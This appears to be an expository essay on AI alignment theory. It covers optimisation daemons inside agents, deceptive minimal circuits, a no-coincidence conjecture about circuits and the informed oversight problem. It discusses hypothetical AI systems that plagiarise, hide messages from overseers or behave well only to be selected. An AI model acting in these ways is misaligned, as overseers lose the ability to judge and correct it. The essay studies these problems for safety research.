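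Whether the agent as a whole knows that $t$ is treacherous depends on what the civilisation has kept. If the two primes are still in the simulation's memory, the agent could try dividing the product by every 1,024-bit stretch of that memory until one divides it exactly. It would then have the prime and could read off the digit. If the civilisation has erased the primes and kept only a mark against the design it meant to send, a short readout could copy the mark, but the agent couldn't tell what the mark meant.

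### Updating on every internal computation

Taylor finds it odd to assume that the civilisation can observe something the agent can't. An ideal agent running the simulation ought to be able to learn whatever logical facts the civilisation learns.

As a remedy, Taylor suggests that it might be possible to design an agent that updates on every logical fact computed anywhere inside it, meaning that it revises its probabilities to take account of each one. Such an agent would learn about $c$ as soon as the civilisation did. It could then pick the clean design, and the civilisation couldn't manipulate it, because the civilisation's message would contain nothing the agent didn't already know.

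It isn't obvious what counts as a logical fact computed inside the agent. When a computer runs a program, it establishes facts such as "after 5,000 steps, there is a 1 in memory cell 312". The agent can easily update on those by keeping a record of the simulation. But if the civilisation writes in code, the agent may have a complete record and still not know which design is clean. Taylor describes the goal as ensuring that the civilisation's observations contain no information that the agent's observations lack. A complete record would achieve this in Shannon's sense of information, but it wouldn't make the information usable. To choose a better rocket, the agent needs the facts in a form it can apply to rockets.

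Taylor thinks her remedy would fail mainly if two conditions both held. The first is that simulating agents with different values is the most efficient way to learn some fact that isn't about those agents. The second is that the agent can't update directly on what the simulated agents are thinking. If only the first held, the agent could run the simulation and update on their thinking itself. If only the second held, it could avoid such simulations and use another method that was just as efficient.

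There is some reason to doubt the first condition. If an alien engineer calculates an engine's thrust while plotting to take over Neptune, it seems that the agent could run the calculation without the plotting. *Open question* starts from a similar idea about circuits, that a daemon contains a smaller circuit that does its useful work. But this would help the agent only if it could find the useful part, and it might not be able to separate the engineer's calculation from her reasons for doing it.

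### Traders in a logical inductor

Taylor points out that something like this happens in *logical inductors*, a kind of reasoner that she and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in 2016. A logical inductor uses a kind of market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. Each statement has a share that pays £1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the statement. If a share in "the millionth binary digit of π is 1" costs 50p, the inductor assigns that statement a probability of 50%.

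The traders in this market are programs that the inductor runs, each with its own rule for buying and selling. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. If a trader has a fast method of predicting certain digits, it will buy shares at 50p that turn out to be worth £1. As it gets richer, its orders have more influence on the prices, which move towards its predictions. In the long run, the inductor's probabilities reflect every pattern that a reasonably fast program could exploit.

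So a trader can know something before the inductor does. At first, as Taylor notes, the inductor can use this knowledge only through the trader's orders, which are like the message the agent gets from the civilisation. The inductor learns little from an order. A trader that buys shares in the claim that a number is prime may have tested the number, or it may want to raise the price because somebody will base a decision on that price.

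The market does make such manipulation expensive. Suppose a trader has earned £1,000 from accurate predictions and spends all of it on shares in a false statement at an average price of 80p. It loses the whole £1,000 when someone disproves the statement. But if the proof takes centuries, the price may mislead anyone who uses it in the meantime. The trader has then gained influence on questions the market can settle and used it on one the market can't settle yet, much like a civilisation that sends clean designs for small projects to win the agent's trust.

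Under Taylor's remedy, the inductor would update on each order and on the calculations that led to it. Logical inductors don't do this, and she says they are not ideal agents.

### The problem of running time

An agent with unlimited computing power would never need to ask the aliens, because it could try every design itself. So an ideal agent in Taylor's sense must make the best use of limited computing power, and the remedy may require too much computation for such an agent.

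A commenter on Taylor's post imagines an agent that can reliably solve a problem of size $n$ in about $2^n$ steps. The agent also has a program that it only partly understands, which gives nearly the same answers in about $n^2$ steps. When $n$ is 100, the reliable method takes $1.27\times10^{30}$ steps and the program takes 10,000, so the agent will want to use the program. But the program's answers have a small bias, and the agent doesn't know what it is. The commenter thinks it would make sense for the agent to treat the program as a presumed enemy that acts on logical facts the agent lacks.

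It can make sense to treat the program as an enemy even if its bias is small. Suppose the agent uses it for 1,000 decisions about the rocket, ten of which could hand control to someone else. If the program gets 1% of its answers wrong at random, it will make ten mistakes, and on average only 0.1 of them will affect those ten decisions. If someone has chosen where the mistakes go, all ten could affect those decisions.

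Another comment replies that the agent must have some reason to believe that the fast program approximates the slow method. That reason may also let the agent learn the logical facts the program uses. For example, the agent might learn how the program works from a proof that it is nearly always right. This approach seems less promising if the agent has only tested the program. When $n$ is 20, the slow method takes about a million steps, so the agent can easily compare the two. But a program that agreed with the slow method on every small problem could still be biased on large ones, where nobody can check.

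The discussion ends with the objection that learning the facts might take an unreasonable amount of time. The commenter thinks the agent as a whole could probably get the information from its parts, but that this would conflict with running efficiently. The commenter compares this with the question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe it can't, but nobody has proved it.

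Taylor's original model has the same structure as those problems, since checking a design is easy and finding one seems to be hard. But the comparison is only an intuition, as the commenter says. The agent has to extract a design from a computation that has already found one, rather than find it from scratch. Extracting it may be easy or hard, depending on how the computation stores its results. An overseer trying to follow a faster system's reasoning faces the same difficulty.

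### An immune system

Twelve days after her first post, Taylor published a different view in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. She still thought that in some cases an ideal agent could probably just update on what its subagents had observed, but she no longer thought this was true in general. She now expected a maximally efficient agent to contain daemons and to spend some resources protecting itself from them.

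She pictures such an agent as a tree. The agent's main goal is at the top, and below it are subagents that each pursue part of that goal. They have subagents of their own, and so on. At every level there is some chance that a goal will be corrupted on its way down, which would produce a daemon. Even a small chance adds up in a large tree. If each subagent has three subagents, the tenth level down has 59,049. If 1% of those end up with the wrong goal, the agent has about 590 daemons at that level alone.

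Daemons face the same problem, so they won't necessarily win. A daemon that takes over an agent has to run that agent, and will have subagents that could become daemons too. It must protect itself or lose control in turn. Taylor concludes that, unless it is "daemons all the way down", this process must eventually stop at an agent with effective protection. She therefore suspects that at least one kind of protection is compatible with maximal efficiency, although she says her argument isn't very formal.

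She compares this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then gather food as a whale does, and it would need defences against cancers of its own. Any organism that could live as whales do would have to devote some resources to preventing cancer, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage to creatures that might replace them. Similarly, an agent that devotes a tenth of its resources to its immune system is at little risk from competitors that must do the same.

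An immune system protects an agent only from the threats it was built for. Taylor considers an agent that runs on a physical computer but cares only about what happens in an idealised, purely mathematical one. On some physical machines, a program can carry out a *row hammer* attack, reading one row of memory so often that it changes bits in the next row, which it has no permission to write to. The agent has no reason to guard against this attack because it is impossible in the idealised computer. Its immune system would deal with subagents that exploit errors in its statistical estimates but ignore those that exploit its memory chips.

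Taylor notes that such an agent might find faults in its hardware anyway, because most efficient ways of reasoning about logic involve some learning from experience. But if the agent contains daemons, some hardware failures will be deliberate attacks, which are harder to deal with than random faults. She suggests it might help to design the agent to have little effect on any world, including the physical one.

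### The price of security

Giving up some efficiency for better protection could also be worthwhile, but it might be expensive. To show why, Taylor imagines the whole world spending 10% more on security so that no nation can take it over. Each nation then spends 10% more to protect itself from its cities, each city does the same to protect itself from individuals, and so on down to the structures inside cells. The total rises by far more than 10%.

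How much more depends on how the costs combine. Suppose that an agent has ten levels, and that better security at each one costs an extra 10%. If every level's extra cost is 10% of the original budget, the costs add, and the total doubles:

$$1+10\times0.1=2.$$

But security is itself work that subagents do, and those subagents need guarding as well. In that case, 100 hours of work at one level require 110 hours at the next, 121 hours at the one after that, and so on. The costs compound, and after ten levels the total has gone up by a factor of

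$$1.1^{10}\approx2.6.$$

The difference grows with the number of levels.

| Levels | Total cost if the costs add | Total cost if they compound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 times the original | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 3 times | 6.7 times |
| 30 | 4 times | 17.4 times |

If each subagent has two subagents of its own, ten levels are enough for about a thousand parts at the bottom, and twenty are enough for a million. So if the overhead from each level adds, the total grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of parts. If it compounds, the total grows roughly as the number of parts to the power of 0.14. Either way, no fixed factor covers the overhead for agents of every size. Taylor isn't sure how realistic this picture is, but she thinks the possibility will make a formal analysis of AI alignment more difficult. Anyone who wants to trade efficiency for safety would have to show that the agent could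 still perform well.

### Could daemons decide what agents want?

These drawbacks matter for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could care only about making paperclips. A stronger version adds that an agent's goal doesn't affect how efficient the agent can be, except that some goals are harder to achieve than others.

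The strong version can still be true if every agent needs the same immune system, because paperclip-makers and philanthropists would then spend the same resources on it. One reply to Taylor's second post describes how it could fail. Perhaps every daemon contains daemons of its own. A sophisticated daemon might accept that its own daemons will sometimes take it over, because on average it gains as much by taking over others. Some daemons might try to cheat by building immune systems, so that they could overthrow their parents without being overthrown themselves. But immune systems use a lot of resources, and if competition inside the agent were fierce enough, these daemons would lose to ones that needed fewer resources.

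Efficient agents would then pursue a compromise among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have. An agent that kept its original goals would have to spend resources on an immune system, and it would need more resources for this as its complexity increased. The commenter thinks that, on these assumptions, the orthogonality thesis is probably false. The weaker version would still hold, because one could build a very capable agent with any goal, but that agent would be at a disadvantage against agents that let their daemons take over.

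The commenter sees no direct way for humans to prevent this outcome. Humans might be able to coordinate and agree to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent only after confirming that the daemons' values would give humans enough in return. But the commenter finds this kind of trade extremely confusing and doubts that humans will work it out.

The commenter is much less worried about the near future. Logarithmic overhead matters most for proofs about what happens as agents grow without limit, and it would make those proofs fail. In practice, a factor of 2.6 might not be decisive. If the same money bought twice as much computing power every two years, a developer that included the immune system would be less than three years behind one that didn't.

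Another commenter doubts that a well-built mind would grow sophisticated daemons at all, because many powerful methods of optimisation do not seem to produce parts with goals of their own. The human visual system, for instance, never seems to try to take over the rest of the brain. The commenter thinks that attributing certain psychological disorders to daemons is speculative and perhaps a misuse of the word, and that attributing optical illusions to them would be silly.

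The visual system is a capable part that causes no trouble, but it may be harmless because its job is narrow. One of Arbital's conditions for avoiding daemons is that the system being optimised is too restricted to contain one, however strongly it is optimised. Its example is a neural network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. A maximally efficient agent could not restrict all its parts in this way if a more general search would sometimes be faster. Taylor's conclusion is about maximally efficient agents, so a well-built mind could avoid daemons by being slightly less efficient. How much efficiency it would have to give up is unknown, but human vision works well enough to suggest that the loss would be very small for some tasks.

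## Must every plan that works rest on knowledge in a simple form?

The simple-knowledge claim held in Taylor's rocket model because the agent could check everything that mattered about the design it accepted. To see whether the claim holds for planners in general, we can test it along with two weaker versions. In the weak version, if a plan depends on a fact, whatever process chose the plan knew that fact. In the middle version, the agent that carries out the plan knows it. In the strong version, which is the simple-knowledge claim itself, a short, fast readout can recover the fact from the agent's state.

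In the weak and middle versions, "knows" refers to implicit knowledge, which disregards how much reasoning it would take to work a fact out, so having the encrypted appendix is enough to count as knowing its contents. Everyone implicitly knows every logical fact, so for logical facts these two versions are trivially true and only the strong version is informative.

Even the weak version of the claim should leave out facts that affected the process only through another fact that it knew. Suppose the dockers' talks collapsed because their negotiator had a toothache and lost his temper. Without the toothache, there would have been a new contract, and the adviser would have picked the southern port. On the choice account, the plan depended on the toothache, which the adviser had never heard of. But the toothache affected the plan only through the lapsed contract, which he did know about.

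### Choosing by results

The main argument for the weak version is that a search that picks a plan because it succeeds has to compute something that varies with whether the plan succeeds. Suppose the importer has records of 40 autumns, and the southern port closed in about half of them. The firm's software tests a million rules for predicting closures from the spring newspapers. A rule unrelated to the port would match all 40 autumns with probability $2^{-40}$, so the chance that any of the million would do so is about one in a million. If the software finds a rule that matches every time, the rule almost certainly responds to something that precedes closures.

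Christiano discusses searches of this kind in *Towards formalizing universality*. A program looks for a simple rule that correctly labels a set of training images, then applies the rule to a new image. Because the rule worked on the training images, he expects it to carry accurate information about the new image, even if nobody understands how it works. For example, the rule may respond to a curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs.

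A good record can also be luck. If 1,024 advisers each toss a coin every autumn to choose between two ports, on average one of them will be right ten years in a row. If a firm hired him for his record, his next recommendation would still be a coin toss. This is not a counterexample to any version of the claim, because his choices never depended on facts about the ports. But an overseer can't infer knowledge from success without knowing how many candidates there were. Christiano similarly concedes in the comments on his post that a system will sometimes beat a well-informed overseer by making an assumption that looks silly but turns out to be right.

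The search argument also proves less than it seems to, because a search scores only results, not the reasons for them. Suppose the winning rule is to avoid the southern port whenever the local paper prints many letters about the price of bread. People write such letters when wages have fallen behind, and dockers strike for the same reason. The rule's choices then depend on wages, but neither the rule nor the search has any data on wages. The letters don't establish that wages have fallen behind, since a bad harvest could also produce them. The restricted weak version still holds, because wages affected the rule's choices only through the letters. But it holds almost by definition, and it guarantees only that the process had information about some symptom of whatever made the plan a good one.

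### A table of finished answers

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger imagines an AI system that deceives its programmers. Someone who could follow the system's internal reasoning would discover the deception. Hubinger then replaces the system with a table that lists its output for every possible input. The table leads to the same harmful actions but contains no reasoning to inspect.

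The importer could end up with a small table of this kind. Suppose that before leaving the firm, the adviser fills in a card with a port for each month, and writes "north" for October. As before, the reason could be a strike, a flood or his brother-in-law's empty warehouse. If each of these has an independent 20% chance, the probability of "north" is $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%. Someone who reads "north" should therefore raise the probability of a strike from 20% to $0.2/0.488$, or 41%. The adviser knew there would be a strike, but he left that off the card, so no readout can recover it from the card. The weak version still holds, but the middle and strong versions fail for a firm that has only the card.

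Hubinger doesn't expect anyone to build an AI system as a giant table. But a training process can do much of the optimisation and produce a system that does little reasoning of its own. He thinks this could happen in distillation, where developers train one system to reproduce what a more powerful system does.

Christiano replies that an overseer can easily know more than the table contains, even if malicious reasoning went into its design. The training process that produced the table may be much harder to match, and he thinks we should examine that process. His reply brings the question back to the weak version, since the overseer must then examine whoever filled in the card. Hubinger had already pointed out that this could be hard in practice. Making all the internals of a finished system transparent might not be enough unless researchers could do the same for its training.

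Sometimes we can recover an earlier process's reasons as well as its answers. Christiano considers a program that designs a new method of reasoning. We trust the method because we trust the program, and the program had reasons to trust the method. Anyone who understood the program's beliefs would therefore learn those reasons too. Similarly, a mathematician can trust her proof-finding software after only modest testing, because it outputs only proofs that a proof checker has accepted. Christiano worries more about methods supported only by their track record.

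### The smallest circuit for a task

If tables and daemons take up space, the smallest system might contain neither. In *Open question*, Christiano gives a further reason to think that the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemon. Suppose a daemon makes good predictions only to keep its developers using it. Part of its circuit has to work out whether to predict well. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" could give a smaller circuit that would never decide to predict badly.

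This is hard to turn into a proof. The natural method would be to take any circuit that contains a daemon and construct a smaller one that does the same job. But if someone had scrambled the daemon's circuit cryptographically, no efficient procedure could construct the smaller one. The smaller circuit might still exist, so a proof would have to show that it exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

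A circuit without a daemon could still be hard to read. Suppose the adviser avoids the southern port if the contract is lapsing and talks have collapsed, or if the contract is lapsing and the dockers have voted to strike. Writing $A$ for the lapse, $B$ for the collapse and $C$ for the vote, the obvious circuit computes

$$(A\wedge B)\vee(A\wedge C)$$

with three gates, and one of its wires carries the fact that the contract is lapsing and talks have collapsed. The circuit $A\wedge(B\vee C)$ gives the same answers with two gates and has no such wire. In this case a readout can recover the missing fact with a single extra gate. In a circuit with billions of gates, many such savings could leave no short way to recover a fact, so making a circuit as small as possible might even count against the strong version.

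Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that a smallest circuit might not be safe either. He starts with tasks such as labelling an image when given a set of labelled examples, and assumes that the smallest circuit for these tasks uses the examples to find a rule, then applies the rule to the new image. He also assumes that on at least one of the tasks it finds a deceptive rule, which performs well in order to be selected and may behave badly later. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one large task, whose starting state determines which original task comes up. The smallest circuit for the large task is the one he started with, so on at least one input it will find and run a deceptive rule. The circuit may contain no daemon when it starts and still find one, because a small circuit for finding rules doesn't necessarily find small rules.

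One commenter asks why the smallest circuit would learn when it could have a finished rule for each task built in. Hubinger answers that stored rules need more space as the number of tasks grows, while the size of a learning circuit stays roughly the same. If each stored rule needed 1,000 gates and a learner needed ten million, the learner would be smaller for anything over 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepts that a table can't handle unlimited inputs, but still expects good shortcuts for solving the problem directly to beat learning.

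Another commenter points out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It would work for any yes-or-no property of a rule and its situation, including "relies on a fact that no short readout can recover". If learning produces even one rule with this property, the smallest circuit for the combined task will run it. So a size limit on the whole circuit cannot establish the strong version unless something also constrains the rules that the circuit learns. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it open.

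### Simulated people

Programs selected by a search can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. In the easiest of Christiano's cases, the program makes short deductions from statements such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If it deduces that Bob is lying, it adds that to its statements, and a short readout can copy it.

Suppose instead that the program runs an atom-by-atom simulation, like the one with the smile, of a room containing Alice and Bob. It uses the final state to answer a question, such as whether Alice will still be in the room in ten minutes. The program predicts that she won't, and the importer arranges a taxi for her. In the simulation, Alice walks out because she realises that Bob is lying, but the program has no variable for lies.

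The middle version still holds if what people think depends on what their brains are doing. If Bob had been telling the truth, the atoms in his brain would have been arranged differently, so the state of the simulation determines whether he is lying. As with the smile, whether the strong version holds depends on how long a readout we allow. The program must already contain a way to get from atoms to the kind of answer it was selected for, such as who is in the room, but its selection didn't require a way to get from atoms to whether someone is lying.

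Christiano suggests looking for "bridging" hypotheses, which link the low-level facts in a model to high-level facts about the world. A hypothesis that links certain patterns of atoms to lying would gain support if it explained other things we know about Alice and Bob. He hopes finding such a hypothesis would not be much harder than finding the physics. The search selected the physics because it explained high-level facts, so the physics must already encode part of the link.

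### A predictor that nobody can explain

Physics at least gives us a reason to expect the simulation to work. Christiano's hardest example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise, using a method that looks nothing like forecasting. It fills in a square table with one row and one column for each statement in a list. The cell for two statements is meant to hold the probability that both are true, which restricts the numbers that can go in the cells. The program picks the permitted table with the largest *determinant*, a number that one can calculate from any square table. Christiano maximises the logarithm of the determinant, which selects the same table.

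Suppose there are only three statements. One is always true, another is that the market will rise tomorrow, and the last is that the central bank will cut interest rates tonight. Let $p$ be the probability of a rise and $q$ the probability of a cut, and suppose a cut would guarantee a rise. The probability of a cut and a rise together is then just $q$, so the table and its determinant are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&p&q\\p&p&q\\q&q&q\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det = q\,(p-q)\,(1-p).$$

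The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. Then $q$ is 1/3 and $p$ is 2/3, so the program predicts a rise with probability 2/3. This is sensible if nothing else is known, because it gives equal weight to a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. But it isn't obvious why maximising a determinant should keep giving sensible answers with thousands of statements.

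Christiano chose the example partly because there is a kind of argument for why the method should work. But he doubts that an overseer could rely on having that argument, since it might be much harder to find than the program, and a version she could follow might be much longer than the program. He also doubts that every good method has a clear argument for it, so he uses this one as a stand-in for those that have none.

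If someone labels the rows, the strong version holds, because a very short readout can look up the probability of any statement in the cell where its row meets its own column. But the program works just as well without labels, and then an overseer can see thousands of probabilities without knowing what any of them is about. So the strong version depends on whether a short description of the right labels exists.

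Christiano gives a reason to think that every plan that works rests on knowledge in a simple form. Someone who sees the program succeed will look for a simpler explanation than "this program happens to work". Suppose she guesses a labelling. She then has to explain why the restrictions on the table agree with what she knows about the labelled statements, and why the program predicts well. She could explain these separately, or she could suppose that tables with large determinants describe the world under this labelling, which would explain both. If the separate explanations took 30 bits each and the joint one took 40, and each extra bit halved a hypothesis's initial probability, the joint one would start out about a million ($2^{20}$) times more probable.

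The joint explanation includes the labelling, so it also provides a readout. If the true labelling were always part of the simplest explanation of a program's success, every successful program would have a fairly short readout. This seems to be the best argument for the strong version, but Christiano calls it "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers such cases. A false labelling might also be simple and fit everything observed so far.

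### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Some programs may work for no reason, leaving no explanation for the overseer to find. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, he would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if nobody could prove it.

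In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ binary digits to $3n$ binary digits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm $V$, which takes a circuit and a string of advice $a$ and runs in polynomial time, such that:

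- for every $C$ with the property $P$, there is some $a$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C,a)=1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such $a$.

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate is one of the $8!=40{,}320$ three-wire reversible gates.

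The property $P$ is the outrageous coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit scrambled them completely, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an output that ends in $n$ zeros, so the chance that none of them does is about

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

When $n$ is 10, there are about a million such inputs, and we would expect about a thousand of them to produce such an output. The chance that none does is less than one in $10^{444}$. Still, some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every digit. It turns the final zeros into ones, and anyone who looks at its gates can see why $P$ holds. The conjecture is roughly that every circuit with this property has some structure that can be described in short advice.

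If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, meaning that whenever a search of this kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Neyman, like most complexity theorists, thinks this is false. With 99%, $V$ only has to detect that a circuit is nonrandom in a way that might explain $P$, and it can misclassify some circuits. For example, a circuit might pass the first $n$ digits through unchanged and scramble the rest. Its chance of having the property is about $1/e$, or 37%, so $V$ has to accept such circuits even though most of them lack it.

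### What the conjecture would show

The conjecture is about what a circuit does, so even if it is true, it implies nothing about facts outside the circuit, such as when a contract ran out. It also leaves open where the advice comes from. A readout has to find the fact in the agent's state, but the advice could contain the results of work the agent never did. The advice could also be about as long as the description of the circuit, and for a large system that is much longer than a readout should be. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a commenter asks whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation of a neural network's good performance. The reply is that an explanation would have to include many of the regularities the network had memorised, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

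The conjecture is compatible with hidden knowledge, because short advice can exist without an overseer having it. Suppose the adviser takes the circuit that flips every digit and disguises it by repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. The result might look random to everyone else. The list of replacements would serve as advice, since $V$ could check them one at a time, but only the adviser has the list.

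If the conjecture is false, that wouldn't refute the simple-knowledge claim either. Suppose a circuit has the property $P$ for no reason that short advice can convey. Someone who chose the circuit because of $P$ must have had some way to tell that it has $P$. When $n$ is 50, testing every relevant input would take $2^{100}$ runs. Passing a thousand tests would be almost no evidence for $P$, because a random circuit would almost certainly pass them too. So a plan's success might depend on the property, but without an explanation, the property could hardly have influenced anyone's choice of that plan.

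In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) think that if the conjecture is true, this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure that makes it feasible to interpret AI systems. If it is false, they would expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models.

### Evidence and progress since 2025

Neyman reports that the Center has randomly sampled small reversible circuits with the property $P$. In each case, the reason the circuit had the property was obvious from looking at it, though this may not be true of large circuits. The Center had earlier proved a similar principle for graphs with far too many triangles, but decided that the setting was too simple to show much. It suspects that the conjecture, if true, may be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out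 that some circuit has the property purely by chance.

One critic in the discussion argues that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The Center's Jacob Hilton agrees that ordinary coincidences can occur without a reason. There are 1,024 statements that take ten bits to specify, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The property $P$ is so improbable that no circuit should have it by chance. Even so, one defender of the conjecture says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

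*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra technical assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. In that version, $V$ could reject any fraction short of 100% of the circuits without the property, though the work needed might grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false but expects it to be very hard to refute. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP.

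Dunbar and Aaronson take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They need random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent, so that it would be an outrageous coincidence if none of a set of inputs gave an output with every number negative. They show that this depends on the *activation function*, which each unit applies to its total input. In very wide and deep networks, a nonlinear activation function makes the outputs almost independent exactly when its average over a standard normal distribution is zero. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, doesn't meet this condition because its average is positive. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after successive ReLU layers. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4, from ReLU makes its average zero, and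 the correlations then fall to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a setting for the conjecture but do not try to settle it.

The Alignment Research Center has moved on to a more practical goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Nobody has yet proved or refuted the conjecture, as far as the Center's later posts and the work above show.

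The strong version of the claim has not been proved, and it is false for lookup tables. The table shows how each version holds up against each objection when the claim excludes facts that reached the process only through other facts it knew.

| Objection | The process that chose the plan knew the fact | The agent that acts knows it | The agent knows it in a simple form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some plans succeed by luck | Survives, because the choice did not depend on the fact | Survives, for the same reason | Survives, for the same reason |
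| A lookup table holds answers without reasons | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| A smallest circuit may learn new rules as it runs | Survives | Survives once the circuit has learned the rule | Open |
| A simulation of Alice and Bob has no variable for lies | Survives | Survives | Depends on how long a readout may be |
| The determinant program works without labels | Survives | Survives | Survives only if a short description of the labels exists |
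| A circuit may have a surprising property for no reason | Trivially true, because this is a logical fact | Trivially true | Open, though such a property could hardly influence a choice |

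## Can an overseer know everything that the agent knows?

An overseer can't count on finding a short readout for every fact that an agent's plans rely on. She could instead try to know everything the agent knows, but even an overseer who is smarter than the agent can lack a fact that the agent happened to come across.

### The informed oversight problem

Suppose a publisher trains an AI system to write original short stories. An editor oversees the training and rewards each story according to how good she thinks it is. She writes and judges stories better than the system does. The system then copies a story from one of the ten million books it has access to. The editor hasn't read that book and can't compare the story with all ten million, so she rewards the system for a fine original story. She could confirm the copying in a minute if she knew which book to open, but only the system knows.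 Christiano used plagiarism in this way to illustrate the informed oversight problem.

Arbital states the problem more formally. Let $U(y)$ be the value of an action $y$ to the overseer, and let $B(y)$ be the reward she gives for it. An agent that maximises $B(y)$ will also maximise $U(y)$, as far as it can tell, if $B(y)$ is an *efficient estimate* of $U(y)$ relative to the agent. Roughly, this means the agent can't predict when the overseer's estimate will be too high or too low.

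An estimate can be right on average without being efficient. Suppose an original story of professional standard is worth 10 to the editor, a copied one is worth −10, and 10% of the stories she sees at this standard are copies. If she can't tell which ones are copies, she should reward each with $0.9\times10+0.1\times(-10)=8$. The system can write a weaker original story, which she correctly values at 6, or copy a professional one and get 8. It will copy, because it knows her estimate for this particular story is 18 too high.

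In another of Arbital's examples, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and the overseer wants to know whether the entries belong to a full solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution probably won't match the agent's entries. In a third example, an agent draws pictures of cats, and some of the pictures may contain secret messages that the overseer can't detect.

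A comment on the page points out a difference between these examples. The Sudoku agent can prove that its entries are good by showing the rest of its solution, so the overseer can reward it for doing so. But while there can be a short proof that a picture contains a message or that a story was copied, there is no short proof of the opposite. In those cases, the overseer needs the agent to give her arguments against its own action.

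She could ask to see the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, but then she would have to understand how the agent thinks. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tries to avoid this by assuming that we can describe a set of pieces of advice that always includes at least one that would let the overseer detect the concealment. For the copied story, the set could be a catalogue of the ten million books. If the editor compared each story with one book chosen at random, she would catch a copy one time in ten million, so the penalty would have to be more than ten million times what the system gains by copying. Saunders acknowledges that in more general cases it would be hard to describe the set or to estimate the probability of detection.

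### What it means to be better informed

Ascription universality is Christiano's attempt to define an overseer who doesn't have this problem. *Towards formalizing universality* first explains how to ascribe beliefs to the overseer and the agent. We find out what the overseer believes by asking her in some fixed language. If she answers "probably" when we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes, we take that as her belief. This wouldn't work for someone who lied or didn't speak the language, but it suits a system built to answer questions.

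The agent might lie, so the definition allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, we could assume a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it thinks a pawn is worth three extra turns. Or we could assume it is trying to play like a human, and infer what it thinks a human would do. If a system answers differently in Spanish and English, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. Christiano doesn't try to decide which beliefs the system really holds, because he wants the overseer to be better informed than the system whichever beliefs we ascribe to it.

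"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything. Suppose a die shows 2, and someone learns only that it doesn't show 4. She knows more than before, but her probability that the number is even has fallen from 1/2 to 2/5, although the number is even.

Christiano instead makes the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Let $E[X]$ be the observer's expectation of some quantity $X$, let $E_1[X]$ be the overseer's, and let $E_2[X]$ be the one we ascribe to the agent. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's, from this observer's point of view, if

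$$E\big[X\mid\Phi(E_1,E_2)\big]=E\big[E_1[X]\mid\Phi(E_1,E_2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$. A bounded quantity is one that stays within fixed limits, such as a variable that is 1 if the dockers strike and 0 if they don't. $\Phi(E_1,E_2)$ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer puts the chance of a strike at about 70% and the agent puts it at about 20%". A nice property is, roughly, one that is simple to define and that we could confirm by looking up a limited number of the two sides' expectations to a limited precision. The left side of the equation is what the observer expects $X$ to be once she has learned $\Phi$. The right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate of $X$ to be. So whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, she goes along with the overseer.

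Suppose the importer's director is the observer, and she has hired an auditor to oversee the adviser. The adviser knows whether there will be a strike, but the auditor always puts the chance at 50%. If the director learns that the adviser is certain of a strike, the left side becomes 1 and the right side stays at 0.5, so the auditor's beliefs do not dominate the adviser's. If the auditor knew everything the adviser knew, both sides would be 1. If the director heard 70% from such an auditor and 20% from the adviser, she would settle on 70%, because the auditor would already have accounted for whatever made the adviser say 20%.

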